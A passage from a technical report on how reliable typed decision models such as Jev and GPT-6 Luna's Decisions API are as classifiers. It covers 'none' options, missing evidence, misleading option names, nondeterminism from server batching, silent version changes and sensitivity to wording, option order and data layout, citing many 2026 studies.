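A developer can also reject an answer whenever the probability of "none" exceeds a chosen cut-off, but a cut-off that suits one task may fail on another. When the researchers fitted a cut-off for Jev on encyclopedia entries and applied it to texts labelled by emotion, it rejected 69.3% of the texts whose right label was available. The cut-off fitted on the emotion texts was 1.00, which no probability can exceed, so it rejected nothing on the other tasks, even when the right label was missing.

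Medical questions are harder still. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), Du, Zhao and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models, and Jev 1.14's fell from about 78% to 66%. Jev picked "none of the above" for only 71% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 cases where the right diagnosis was not on the list. GPT-6 Luna picked "none of the above" in 4 of them and Microsoft-Decision-1 in 3. Laya picked it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was listed. No other model picked it in any of the 18 cases.

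The poor results come from only eighteen cases, but they have a plausible explanation. Two joint diseases can share most of their symptoms, so the wrong one still looks like a reasonable answer, whereas a request to book a flight looks nothing like a question about a bank balance. An "other" option is easy to add and worth including, but a support desk with similar categories can't count on it to catch most of the tickets that fit none of them.

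### When the state lacks the information

Suppose the harness shortens a long email thread to fit the model's input limit and cuts the message in which the customer explains what they want. The model still has every option, but nothing to base its answer on.

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested this with documents that contained only filler text. The encoder still answered, with a mean confidence of 0.57 on 800 tokens of filler. Two further-trained versions averaged 0.67 and 0.83, close to their confidence on documents with evidence. On a three-option sentiment question, the original version gave the same answer for 90.7% of the filler documents. Its accuracy depended only on how common that answer was. If 60% of the test documents were positive, a model that always answered "positive" would score 60% without any evidence.

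Jev has a similar problem. Its confidence can stay high when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer, according to *Beyond Answer Confidence* (Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, 2026), which Demir cites.

If 90% of the customers who write to a certain address want refunds, 0.90 is a sensible estimate even for a blank email sent there. But the program receives the same 0.90 whether the email is blank or contains a clear request, and a model's default answer may not match what this company's customers usually want. A developer who wants to issue refunds only on an explicit request therefore needs more information than the probability.

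*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that large language models often answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text is insufficient. They also sometimes answer correctly from memory without enough text. Giving them an option such as "I don't know" does not help much. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's test included 162 questions for which "I don't know or cannot answer" was the correct option. Jev picked it for 10.5% of them, and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. On research abstracts with inconclusive findings, Jev gave the correct answer, "maybe", in 15 of 55 cases, and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning did so in about as many.

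Jev also rarely uses such an option when a question is merely too hard for it. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 738 questions an extra option, which was to hand the question to a stronger model. Jev chose it for 1.6% of them, including only 3 of the 40 questions it had got wrong. In Du and colleagues' test, Jev used an "abstain" option on about 4.5% of clinical questions, and its accuracy on the rest was at most half a percentage point higher than its original accuracy on all of them. Training can make the option more useful. Yang and colleagues trained the open model Kev-4B to hand over questions like those it tended to get wrong, and the share of its errors that it handed over rose from 23% to 47%.

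Another remedy is to check whether the state is sufficient before asking for the decision. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that does this when answering questions from retrieved documents. If the evidence looks insufficient, the program searches again, provided it has budget left and estimates at least a 10% chance that another search will make the question answerable; otherwise it abstains. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a model to estimate, before it answers, how likely the current evidence is to lead to a correct answer.

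With Jev, a developer could ask a Noul question such as "Does the ticket say what the customer wants?" But the answer would come from the same model, and Jev is not very good at checking its own input. Yang and colleagues gave Jev logs of people joining and leaving projects, each with a one-line summary of one person's current projects. Some summaries were out of date because they left out the last change. When asked whether the summary was correct, Jev accepted 91% of the correct ones but rejected only 62% of the outdated ones. In the longest logs, it rejected at most 7% of the summaries that left out one of just two changes.

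On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, reasoning first raised the share of outdated summaries that Qwen3.8-27B rejected from 74% in a single pass to 95%. Jev rejected 70%. Some checks need only ordinary code, such as whether the payment history is empty, whether the harness shortened the thread, or whether the summary is older than the last entry in the log.

### When an option's name and definition disagree

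In a Choice question, each option can have a short name and a written definition. Developers put the company's rule in the definition, for example that "escalate" applies only to customers on the Enterprise plan who ask for a refund. The name is supposed to be only a label for the answer.

Sun and colleagues swapped the definitions of the answers to test whether models follow them. In one of their 1,200 two-option questions, "no" originally meant "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" meant "A human should inspect this run". After the swap, "yes" meant that no attention was needed. The request stated the new meanings, so a model that followed them would make the same decision but answer with the other word.

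Every answer was type-valid, but Laya's decision changed on 76.9% of the questions when the names were "yes" and "no", and on only 6.5% when they were 0 and 1. Jev's changed on 32.5% and 2.1%. With "yes" and "no", Jev's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer, fell from 71.3% to 51.6%, little better than guessing. Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well as 0 and 1, so the harm came mostly from names with a strong meaning of their own, and little came from the swap itself.

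Few developers would define "yes" as no, so these figures overstate the danger in normal use. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) shows that sensible names can also reduce accuracy. Its PolicyBench contains invented support tickets and rules that appear only in the definitions. A version of Laya got 74.2% right when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were called A and B. On three ordinary classification tasks, deleting the definitions did not lower its accuracy.

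Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to how the software writes the prompt. Laya's code puts each option's name before its definition, while VON, another open model, receives only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's prompt without changing its weights, its answers no longer depended on them, and its PolicyBench score rose to 89.1%. When they added names to VON's prompt, its answers began to depend on them too. The typed output is not the cause, because a readout of the language model Qwen2.5-7B also improved, from 78.9% to 90.9%, when the options were called A and B. Jev's prompt format is secret, so nobody outside TypeSafe can check whether the same explanation applies to it.

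Neutral names are the simplest remedy, but they can lower accuracy when the original names carry useful information. Calling the options A and B lowered Laya's accuracy from 84.9% to 79.7% on the ordinary classification tasks. Sun and colleagues found that using letters lowered it from 56.4% to 27.8% on 683 questions with three to sixteen options. Telling the model to ignore the names added only 1.4 points on PolicyBench.

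A developer can test whether names affect a model's answers by sending the same question twice, once with meaningful names and once with neutral ones, and comparing the probabilities. The test needs no labelled examples and works with a hosted model. Developers can also use it to select individual cases for review. On PolicyBench, Laya's two answers disagreed on 19% of the tickets, and its answer under the meaningful names was wrong on about nine in ten of those. On the rest, its accuracy was 89.2%. A confidence threshold would be a poor substitute, because when names contradicted definitions on the classification tasks, Laya's more confident answers were more likely to be wrong.

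## Determinism: sending the same request twice

Asking the same question under two sets of option names can show whether the names affect the answer, but this test works only if the model gives the same answer to identical requests. Many hosted models can give slightly different ones. A developer who sends the refund question twice without changing it may get 0.93 and then 0.91.

How much this matters depends on what has to stay the same. The strictest standard requires identical probabilities, down to the last digit the service reports. A looser one requires only the same label, so the top option might be "billing" both times even if its probability changes. A model that meets either standard today can still answer differently after the vendor's next update.

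A program that always takes the top option needs only the label to stay the same between runs. The refund desk also compares the probability with 0.90, so a change in probability can change the outcome even when the label is the same. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, using a hypothetical workflow with the same threshold. An answer that gets 0.89 in one run goes to a reviewer, but the same answer goes straight through if it gets 0.91 in another.

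### Rounding, and who else is using the server

When a language model writes its answer, it normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.75 comes up in about three draws out of four. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and a readout involves no draw, so in both cases the same request should give the same output.

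Sending the same request to a large language model twice often doesn't produce the same answer, and the explanation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it stores as 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, eight numbers added in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

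A single pass through a language model includes many long sums, and a graphics chip (GPU) shares the work among its cores to save time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes the common explanation that output varies because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. An ordinary pass through a language model also contains no step whose order depends on which core finishes first.

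Servers process requests from different customers together in batches, and the size of the batch varies. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum into pieces, shares them among the cores and adds the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the same ticket can be rounded differently when traffic on the server changes. Only the size of the batch matters, so no text leaks from one customer's request into another's.

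### What it costs to fix the order

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

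The remedy is for the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It must therefore always split the longest sums into pieces of the same length, instead of into as many pieces as the idle cores can use. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The server also became slower, because the software could no longer use the arrangement that best suited the current load. A server running an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after some tuning.

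Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, built on this fix, for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, and the deterministic mode always produced one. The average slowdown was 34%. Each request can also carry a seed that makes random draws repeatable. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At its release, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

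vLLM, another open-source serving program, has a similar mode. An early version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists only Nvidia's H and B series of data-centre chips. By mid-2026 vLLM also supported older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel, and a separate version covered Huawei's Ascend processors. The operator still has to switch the mode on. It is also worth testing on the model in question. In December 2025, Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, a seminar report, found that none of the small models they tried gave batch-independent results with vLLM's first version, although they did not try the model for which its developers had claimed success.

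Anyone who runs an open-weight model can now make it deterministic, but it will run more slowly. The published slowdowns were all measured on text generation, and the slowdown for a readout, which generates no text, could be quite different. Customers of a hosted service have to use whatever mode the provider runs.

### One choice or hundreds

A language model that writes 300 tokens before it answers makes 300 choices, and a rounding difference can change any of them. If each choice had a 0.1% chance of changing, the text would change in about 26% of runs, compared with 0.1% for a readout, which makes only one choice. In real text the risk varies between tokens, because rounding can change a token only when there is an almost equally likely alternative, as the long identical opening of the Feynman texts suggests. But once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so later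 tokens can differ even where rounding alone would not have changed them.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that variation between runs is especially pronounced in reasoning models. Small rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and eventually to different accuracy. The paper also found that the number and type of GPUs affect the output, so two servers with the same weights and settings may still return different outputs for the same request.

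The advantage of a readout comes from its short output, so a language model that writes a single letter under constrained decoding has just as few chances to diverge as a typed decision model. Longer texts can also differ without affecting the decision. For example, two explanations of a double charge may use different words and both end in "billing".

Even a single pass can change its answer when two options are nearly level. With two options, the label depends on the gap between their scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that a different batch size shifts this gap by 0.05 towards the weaker option:

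| Probabilities before | Gap before | Gap after | Probabilities after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 and 0.499 | 0.004 | −0.046 | 0.489 and 0.511 | Changes |
| 0.97 and 0.03 | 3.476 | 3.426 | 0.969 and 0.031 | Stays the same |

Jev's near tie between "ask" and "block" for the coding agent's git command could easily have gone the other way on a repeat. If the code uses a threshold, the decisions that could change are those with scores close to it. At the refund desk, where the threshold is 0.90, a score of 0.905 could drop below it on a repeat, while a score of 0.501 would stay below it every time.

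### Repeat tests on decision models

In autumn 2026, four research teams sent decision models the same requests more than once. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tested whether Jev 1.13 could replace classifiers from published research. When Šuppa and Kopčan repeated their requests, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, almost all at low confidence. Freyer and colleagues asked 13 decision models the same 1,273 four-option medical exam questions three times.

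Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, studied files that tell the code-hosting site GitHub how to build and test software automatically. They asked three models whether the files contained "smells", or bad practices such as leaving a job without a time limit. Each model made the same 1,710 yes/no judgements three times. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked five models twice which reply was better in each of 50 pairs of AI-written replies. Caching was off so that the service could not return a stored answer.

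| Model | Test | Same label in every run | Identical probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Šuppa and Kopčan | 97.3% | – |
| Jev 1.13 | Freyer and colleagues | 98.1% | 44.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | Gheyi and colleagues | 97.1% | 23.5% |
| Jev 1.14 | Subramanian | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Decisions API | Freyer and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Decisions API | Gheyi and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
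| Clef and Clef-flash | Freyer and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Subramanian | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Freyer and colleagues | 96.4% | – |
| d1-ultra | Subramanian | 96% | 0% |
| Solar Decide (Upstage) | Freyer and colleagues | 92.3% | – |

Jev repeats its label about 97 or 98% of the time, but usually with slightly different numbers. In the medical test, the probability of its chosen answer moved by about 0.015 on average between two runs. Most changes on the GitHub files were just as small, but 28 of the 1,710 scores varied by more than 0.1 and one by 0.31, which seems a lot for rounding alone. All 49 judgements that flipped had at least one score between 0.4 and 0.6, as expected from near ties. Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so some that looked identical may have differed in later decimal places.

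The perfect score for Jev 1.14 is weak evidence that the newer version is more consistent, because a model that changed 2.7% of its labels would still give the same labels on all 50 questions about one time in four.

The Decisions API gave identical probabilities in both studies that tested it. Gheyi and colleagues noted that the second run reported no cached input, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's server was reusing earlier work. A hosted service can therefore return the same probabilities to the last reported digit, at least over a few days. But a typed interface does not guarantee this, since Solar Decide, which has the same kind of output, changed its label on almost 8% of the medical questions.

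Overall accuracy does not show most of this variation. Jev scored 88.3%, 88.0% and 88.1% in its three medical runs, but 24 questions did not get the same label every time. The scores stayed close because some answers changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right.

It is still unclear whether language models do better or worse on such questions. Freyer and colleagues, Gheyi and colleagues, and Subramanian all tested language models too, but ran each one on the questions only once. The figures from Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS count different texts, a much stricter test than counting different labels. A fair comparison would have a language model answer the same multiple-choice questions several times with a single letter and several times after reasoning.

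### Voting over repeats

When a model's answers vary, one option is to ask three times and take the majority answer. Gheyi and colleagues tried this with the GitHub files and measured F1, a score that combines how many of the flagged smells were real with how many of the real smells the model flagged. Jev scored 79.69 out of 100 in its first run and 79.64 by majority vote, while the cost rose from $0.22 to $0.67. The other two models gave the same labels every time, so voting could not change their scores.

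A little arithmetic shows why the gain was so small. Suppose a near tie leans the right way, and each run independently gives the right label with a probability of 0.6. The majority of three is then right with a probability of

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If a near-tie favours the wrong answer and each run has a 0.4 probability of being right, the majority has only a 0.352 probability of being right. Voting makes the more likely answer in each case even more likely to be chosen, so it helps overall only if most of the unstable cases favour the correct answer. On the GitHub files, Jev's first answer was wrong in 24 of the 49 unstable cases, about the rate expected from a coin flip.

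Of the 316 errors Jev made in its first run, it repeated 292 in both of the other runs. A repeated readout follows the same computation with only small disturbances, whereas a fresh run of reasoning can reach the answer through different steps.

Disagreement between runs has some value as a warning. Jev was wrong on 49% of the unstable judgements and 17.6% of the stable ones. But a developer who sent only the unstable judgements to a person would catch 7.6% of the errors. The unstable judgements also all had a score near 0.5 in at least one run, so the developer could probably have identified most of them from the first response, without the extra calls.

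### Changes under an unchanged model name

Repeating a request within a few days doesn't show whether the answers will stay the same over weeks. Vendors can update a hosted model, move it to other chips or change the software around it, possibly without changing the model name that customers put in their requests.

In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested nine hosted models twice, about eleven days apart. They asked questions with a known probability, such as the chance of drawing a red token from a bag of 20 tokens, 12 of them red, and turned each answer into decisions by comparing it with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Between the two runs, 0.2% of Clef-flash's decisions changed, compared with about 1% for both versions of Jev and 6.5% for Liquid AI's d1-ultra.

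In the first run, d1-ultra gave more accurate probabilities when the questions about the bags were yes/no than when they were multiple choice. Zhou and colleagues later ran the test twice more. One run showed no clear difference between the two types of question, and in the other multiple choice did better. The first run would therefore have misled a developer who used it to choose yes/no questions.

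Much of the reversal may be ordinary variation between runs rather than the effect of a secret update. The two later runs of d1-ultra also differed from each other in 4.2% of decisions, and Subramanian found that none of its probabilities repeated exactly.

Subramanian got identical probabilities from Perplexity's pplx-decider on every repeated request, but Zhou and colleagues found that 2.6% of its decisions changed between their first two runs. They had sent their requests through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to different providers. Perplexity handled the first run and another company, Makora, handled the later ones, all under the same model name. Zhou and colleagues say that their test cannot separate a change in the model from a change in how a provider runs it.

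In the medical results, too, something may have changed after the first run. The second and third runs of a model called DReX v1.5 gave matching labels on all 1,273 questions, while the first differed from them on 27. Random variation would normally affect all three runs. Freyer and colleagues mention unreported updates as a possible cause of differences between runs in general, but have no way to confirm one. Gheyi and colleagues tested whether harmless edits change the answers of the Decisions API, but they sent the edited files a day after the originals, so an update could also have affected their results.

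An update with a new version number can have a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues found that Jev 1.13 missed the correct probability by 0.21 on average in multiple-choice questions about the bags, and Jev 1.14 by 0.04. Although the new version made smaller errors, a threshold that a developer had tuned to the old version's errors could be wrong for it.

Requesting an exact model version is a sensible first step where the vendor offers one. Developers can also send a fixed set of requests every day and compare the answers with recorded ones. They need to know how often the model's answers normally change, because 10 changed labels in 1,000 would be normal for Jev but alarming for a model that had never changed one. Developers who need more certainty can run an open-weight model themselves, but they have to keep the weights, serving software and chips the same.

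### What determinism is worth

Suppose the desk pays a refund that it should have refused, and a developer wants to find out why. If the model is deterministic, the developer can resend the stored request, get the same 0.93, and then remove one sentence at a time until the score drops. The developer may not be able to reproduce the mistake if the model's output varies.

For an audit, a good log matters more than a repeatable model. If the program stores the state, the questions, the exact model version and the returned probabilities, an auditor can establish what happened even after the vendor has withdrawn the model. Šuppa and Kopčan likewise plan to release the recorded responses from their research so that others can reproduce the results, and they warn that new calls will not reproduce them exactly. An auditor can't tell from a log how the model would have answered a slightly different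 ticket.

Determinism helps most in testing. Suppose a developer rewrites the definition of "account management" and 20 of 1,000 test tickets get a new label. If the model is deterministic, the rewrite caused all 20 changes. With Jev, between 10 and 30 labels might have changed without any rewrite, so the developer first has to run the old version twice to see how many labels change between identical runs. Gheyi and colleagues did this before they tested the effect of edits, and found that two identical runs of Jev differed on about 33 of 1,710 labels.

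Determinism also means that identical tickets get identical treatment, which customers would probably regard as fair, but that treatment can still be wrong. On the GitHub files, with both models at a threshold of 0.5, the perfectly repeatable Decisions API had an F1 of 70.7, while the less repeatable Jev had 79.7. If a harness retries after a bad decision, a deterministic model will make the same mistake again. Clef-flash returned identical probabilities in all three medical runs and got the same 26% of the questions wrong each time.

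## Consistency: asking the same question in another form

A deterministic model can still be inconsistent. Consistency means that the answer stays the same when the request changes only in ways that should not matter, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning. Suppose that, for the same ticket, a model always gives "Does the customer want a refund?" a probability of 0.93 and "Would the customer like their money back?" a probability of 0.86. With a threshold of 0.90, the refund desk pays automatically under the first wording and calls in a member of staff under the second. A consistent model would give both wordings nearly the same probability.

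In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) used OpenAI's Decisions API to classify rows of data. The API gave the same decision whenever they re-sent an identical request, but 23% of its decisions changed when they listed the options in reverse order.

TypeSafe reports that Jev gives similar answers to similar inputs. Outsiders can test this hypothesis, but it is loose because it doesn't specify what counts as similar. TypeSafe's documentation is more cautious about related questions. According to *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), it warns that answers to separate questions may not be logically consistent.

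To test consistency, researchers rewrite a request without changing its meaning and count flips, answers that differ from the answer to the original. As a baseline, they also count flips when the same request is repeated unchanged.

### Wording and framing

Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, generated 500 support tickets and asked for each one's priority from 0 to 4. A written rule determines the right answer. A ticket scores 0 if it only asks a question, 1 if it requests action, and 2 if the customer is blocked or money is at stake. Anger adds a point and a gold or enterprise plan adds another, up to a maximum of 4. For example, a ticket from an angry enterprise customer who wants to change the account's email address scores 3. Sharma and colleagues then restated the whole rule in five other ways.

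| Model | Median accuracy | Worst and best wording | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 87.4% | 70.8% and 94.6% | 20.9% |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 47.6% and 66.0% | 34.2% |
| Kev-4B | 44.6% | 38.2% and 52.8% | 29.2% |
| Laya (English version) | 34.3% | 22.0% and 37.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, answering with a letter | 67.0% | 64.0% and 71.0% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answering with a letter | 52.1% | 33.2% and 58.4% | – |

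Jev flipped least often of the typed decision models, yet its accuracy varied most, by 24 points. This is probably because Jev is usually right, so its flips tend to turn correct answers into wrong ones, whereas a weaker model often flips from one wrong level to another. It is unclear whether typed decision models or language models are steadier, because Gemma's accuracy varied by 7 points and Qwen's by 25. Jev did about as well with its worst wording as Gemma did with its best.

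Wording mattered far less when the ticket contained an obvious cue. When the question was whether the customer was angry, rewording it changed Jev's answer on only 0.3% of tickets. TypeSafe's claim therefore holds up well on easy questions but poorly on questions that require the model to apply a rule.

A trained classifier avoids the problem because its input doesn't include the question. Sharma and colleagues trained one on about 6,000 similar tickets, and it got every test ticket right under every wording. Real tickets vary more than generated ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how accurate the classifier would be in practice, but rewording the question still wouldn't change its answers.

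A larger change is to reframe the question, for example by asking which of two texts is worse instead of which is better. The two questions should lead to opposite picks. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested this with Jev, Clef-flash and pplx-decider on 1,500 pairs of replies to the same request. Clef-flash picked the same reply as both the more helpful and the less helpful one in 67.7% of the pairs. Its agreement with human judges fell from 61.9% to 46.1%, which is below chance. Repeating the original question changed only about 3% of its picks. The other two models' agreement with the judges fell by little more than a percentage point. Agrawal and Mamidi did not test language models.

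It is not always clear which changes in wording should matter. Jev's accuracy stayed at 99% when Sharma and colleagues replaced "Is this a phishing email?" with "Is this email legitimate, i.e. NOT a phishing or social-engineering attack?" It dropped to 76% when they asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a careful person might hesitate to call even a legitimate email safe.

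### Option order

Zhang and colleagues compared four decision models with three language models on three tasks: classifying rows, checking claims against a table, and spotting abnormal records. Renaming or reordering the options changed 2 to 8% of the row classifications made by Jev, Clef and Kev-27B, and 14 to 30% of those made by the open-weight language models Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The two kinds of model differed little on claim checking, where the same changes flipped fewer than 5% of the decision models' verdicts and fewer than 7% of the language models'.

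Clef and Kev-27B are further-trained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, so their training probably made them steadier. Part of Clef's advantage comes from its software, which sorts the options before the model receives them. Any developer could do the same. Sorting makes the answer independent of the order in the request, but the model may still be biased towards whichever option the sorting puts first.

The Decisions API was much less consistent than the other decision models. Reversing the options changed 23% of its row classifications, 12% of its verdicts on claims and 22% of its decisions on abnormal records. At least 92% of the flips went to the option that now came first. A high probability offered limited protection, since 14% of the classifications with a probability of 0.8 or more flipped. A typed interface evidently doesn't guarantee that the order of the options won't affect the answer.

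Order matters more when the options form a scale. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, listed the options in two random orders and compared the answers. Jev 1.13 gave the same answer both times for 98.2% of items with unordered categories, but for only 74.4% of items with graded levels. Accuracy barely changed in either case. Neighbouring levels such as "rude" and "very rude" are often nearly tied, so even a small effect of order can change the answer. Developers can easily avoid this by always listing a scale from lowest to highest.

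### Layout of the state

A program can write the same customer payment history as a table, a list, sentences or JSON (a common format for structured data). In Zhang and colleagues' data, one row describes a blood donor by the time since the last donation, the number of donations, the total amount donated and the time since the first donation. The original request gives these as four numbers in brackets and states the column names separately.

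Changing the format flipped 12 to 21% of each model's row classifications, and shuffling or reversing the columns flipped 15 to 23%. The next table shows the share of decisions that changed under at least one of the six to ten rewrites of the data.

| Model | Classifying rows | Checking claims | Spotting abnormal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Clef | 32% | 23% | 26% |
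| Kev-27B | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Decisions API | 40% | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing its answer | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 34% | 53% |

The figures for GPT-6 Luna writing its answer include ordinary random variation, because Zhang and colleagues ran it at temperature 1. On rows, Clef and Kev-27B did no better than Qwen, the model they are based on. Their training seems to have made them more consistent when the question changes, but not when the data changes.

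These tasks contain many borderline cases, so a support desk with clearer tickets should see fewer flips. As with repeated requests, the flips barely change accuracy, but they matter to a customer whose refund depends on whether the harness wrote the payment history as a list or a table. Of the quarter of row classifications in which Jev was most confident, only 0.9% changed under any rewrite.

In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) found that someone who controls part of the state can also sway the decision models Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and d1 by how they write that part.

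### The number of levels on a scale

A developer who rates urgency from 1 to 5 could just as well use a scale of 1 to 10, and the finer scale should spread the tickets over more levels. Gao and colleagues tested this with 1,400 items from each of three sources, two of toxic comments and one of sentence pairs rated for similarity. Each item already had a fine-grained score. The researchers grouped these scores into as few as 2 or as many as 14 levels, with about the same number of items in each, and asked nine decision models to pick a level for each item.

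They measured how much of the scale a model used by its effective number of levels,

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of items that the model puts on level k. A model that divides the items equally between two levels has an effective number of 2. If it puts 90% on one level and 10% on the other, the number is about 1.4.

With two levels, the effective number of levels Jev used differed from that in the original scores by 4% on average. With 14 levels, the difference was 46%, so Jev used only about half as much of the scale as the original scores did. In one set of comments, it put 66% on level 1, where only about 7% belonged. The difference grew with the number of levels for all nine models. The number of options alone does not explain this, because Jev used up to 14 unordered encyclopedia categories almost perfectly, although those were also much easier to tell apart.

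The test shuffled the levels and counted only each model's top level. A Score question keeps the levels in order and returns an average, which can differ between two tickets that share a top level, so the compression may be milder there. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models that write their ratings also used few of the numbers from 1 to 100.

Agrawal and Mamidi used real Score questions and still found that the scale affects the result. When they replaced a four-level scale for humour with a seven-level one, Jev's ratings fell by 7.6% of the scale's length. Replacing a five-level scale for the relevance of summaries with a three-level one raised its ratings by 5.9%. The new scales also described their levels differently, so the number of levels may not be the only cause. The ranking of the texts hardly changed. Such a change would therefore have little effect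 on a program that picks the ten most urgent tickets, but a program that escalates everything above 70% of the scale might escalate a different number of tickets.

### Yes/no or multiple choice

A developer can ask a model "Does this ticket belong to billing?" or have it choose from a list of teams that includes billing. Zhou and colleagues compared the two forms on 13 models. Some texts described their bags of coloured tokens, where "yes" to "Is the drawn token red?" should get the same probability as "red" in a list of colours. Other texts stated at which turn the customers in 100 chats first became angry. The table gives each model's average distance from the correct probability.

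| Model | Bags, yes/no | Bags, multiple choice | Chats, yes/no | Chats, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Decisions API | 0.001 | 0.161 | 0.000 | 0.154 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.034 | 0.210 | 0.033 | 0.195 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| d1 | 0.136 | 0.224 | 0.399 | 0.262 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.191 | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Luna's error rate depended heavily on the form of the question. When Zhou and colleagues applied their thresholds to its probabilities, 0.1% of the resulting decisions were wrong with yes/no questions and 16.5% with multiple choice. The multiple-choice result was worse than that of a rule that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability, which was wrong 13.9% of the time.

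Neither form is better in general. Microsoft-Decision-1 did better with multiple choice, and d1 did better with yes/no on the bags but with multiple choice on the chats. The better form for GPT-6 Luna switched on a more ordinary task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where its multiple-choice answers were closer to the opinions of 100 human judges. A developer therefore has to compare the forms on the specific task. The form may not matter when the question is easy and has only two options. When Sharma and colleagues turned the question about anger into a choice between "yes" and "no", none of Jev's answers changed.

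The two forms can also disagree about whether the state contains enough information. In *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models named JevK5, not TypeSafe's hosted Jev. They asked each model whether a question was answerable, and separately asked it to choose from two possible answers and "unable to answer". The two responses conflicted in 17% of cases for the largest model and 37% for the smallest.

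### Do the probabilities fit together?

Probabilities for related questions are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false must add up to 1. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so "wants a full refund" must not get a higher probability than "wants a full or partial refund". A developer can check for coherence without knowing the right answers.

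Suppose the model gives "The customer wants a refund" 0.62 and "The customer does not want a refund" 0.55. The sum is 1.17, so at least one number is wrong. Now suppose that two branches of the workflow use a threshold of 0.5:

1. The payment branch asks the first question, gets 0.62 and starts a refund.
2. The reply branch asks the second question, gets 0.55 and writes that no refund is under way because the customer did not ask for one.

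The customer receives money and a letter denying it. Each branch followed its own answer correctly, so neither would report an error.

Li and colleagues looked for such violations in 160 items, made up of 100 sentence pairs and 60 medical research questions. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They compared Jev 1.13 with Qwen3.8-27B. They obtained Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities in two ways, by a readout and by having the model write them.

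| Test | Jev 1.13 | Qwen, readout | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 for a statement and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
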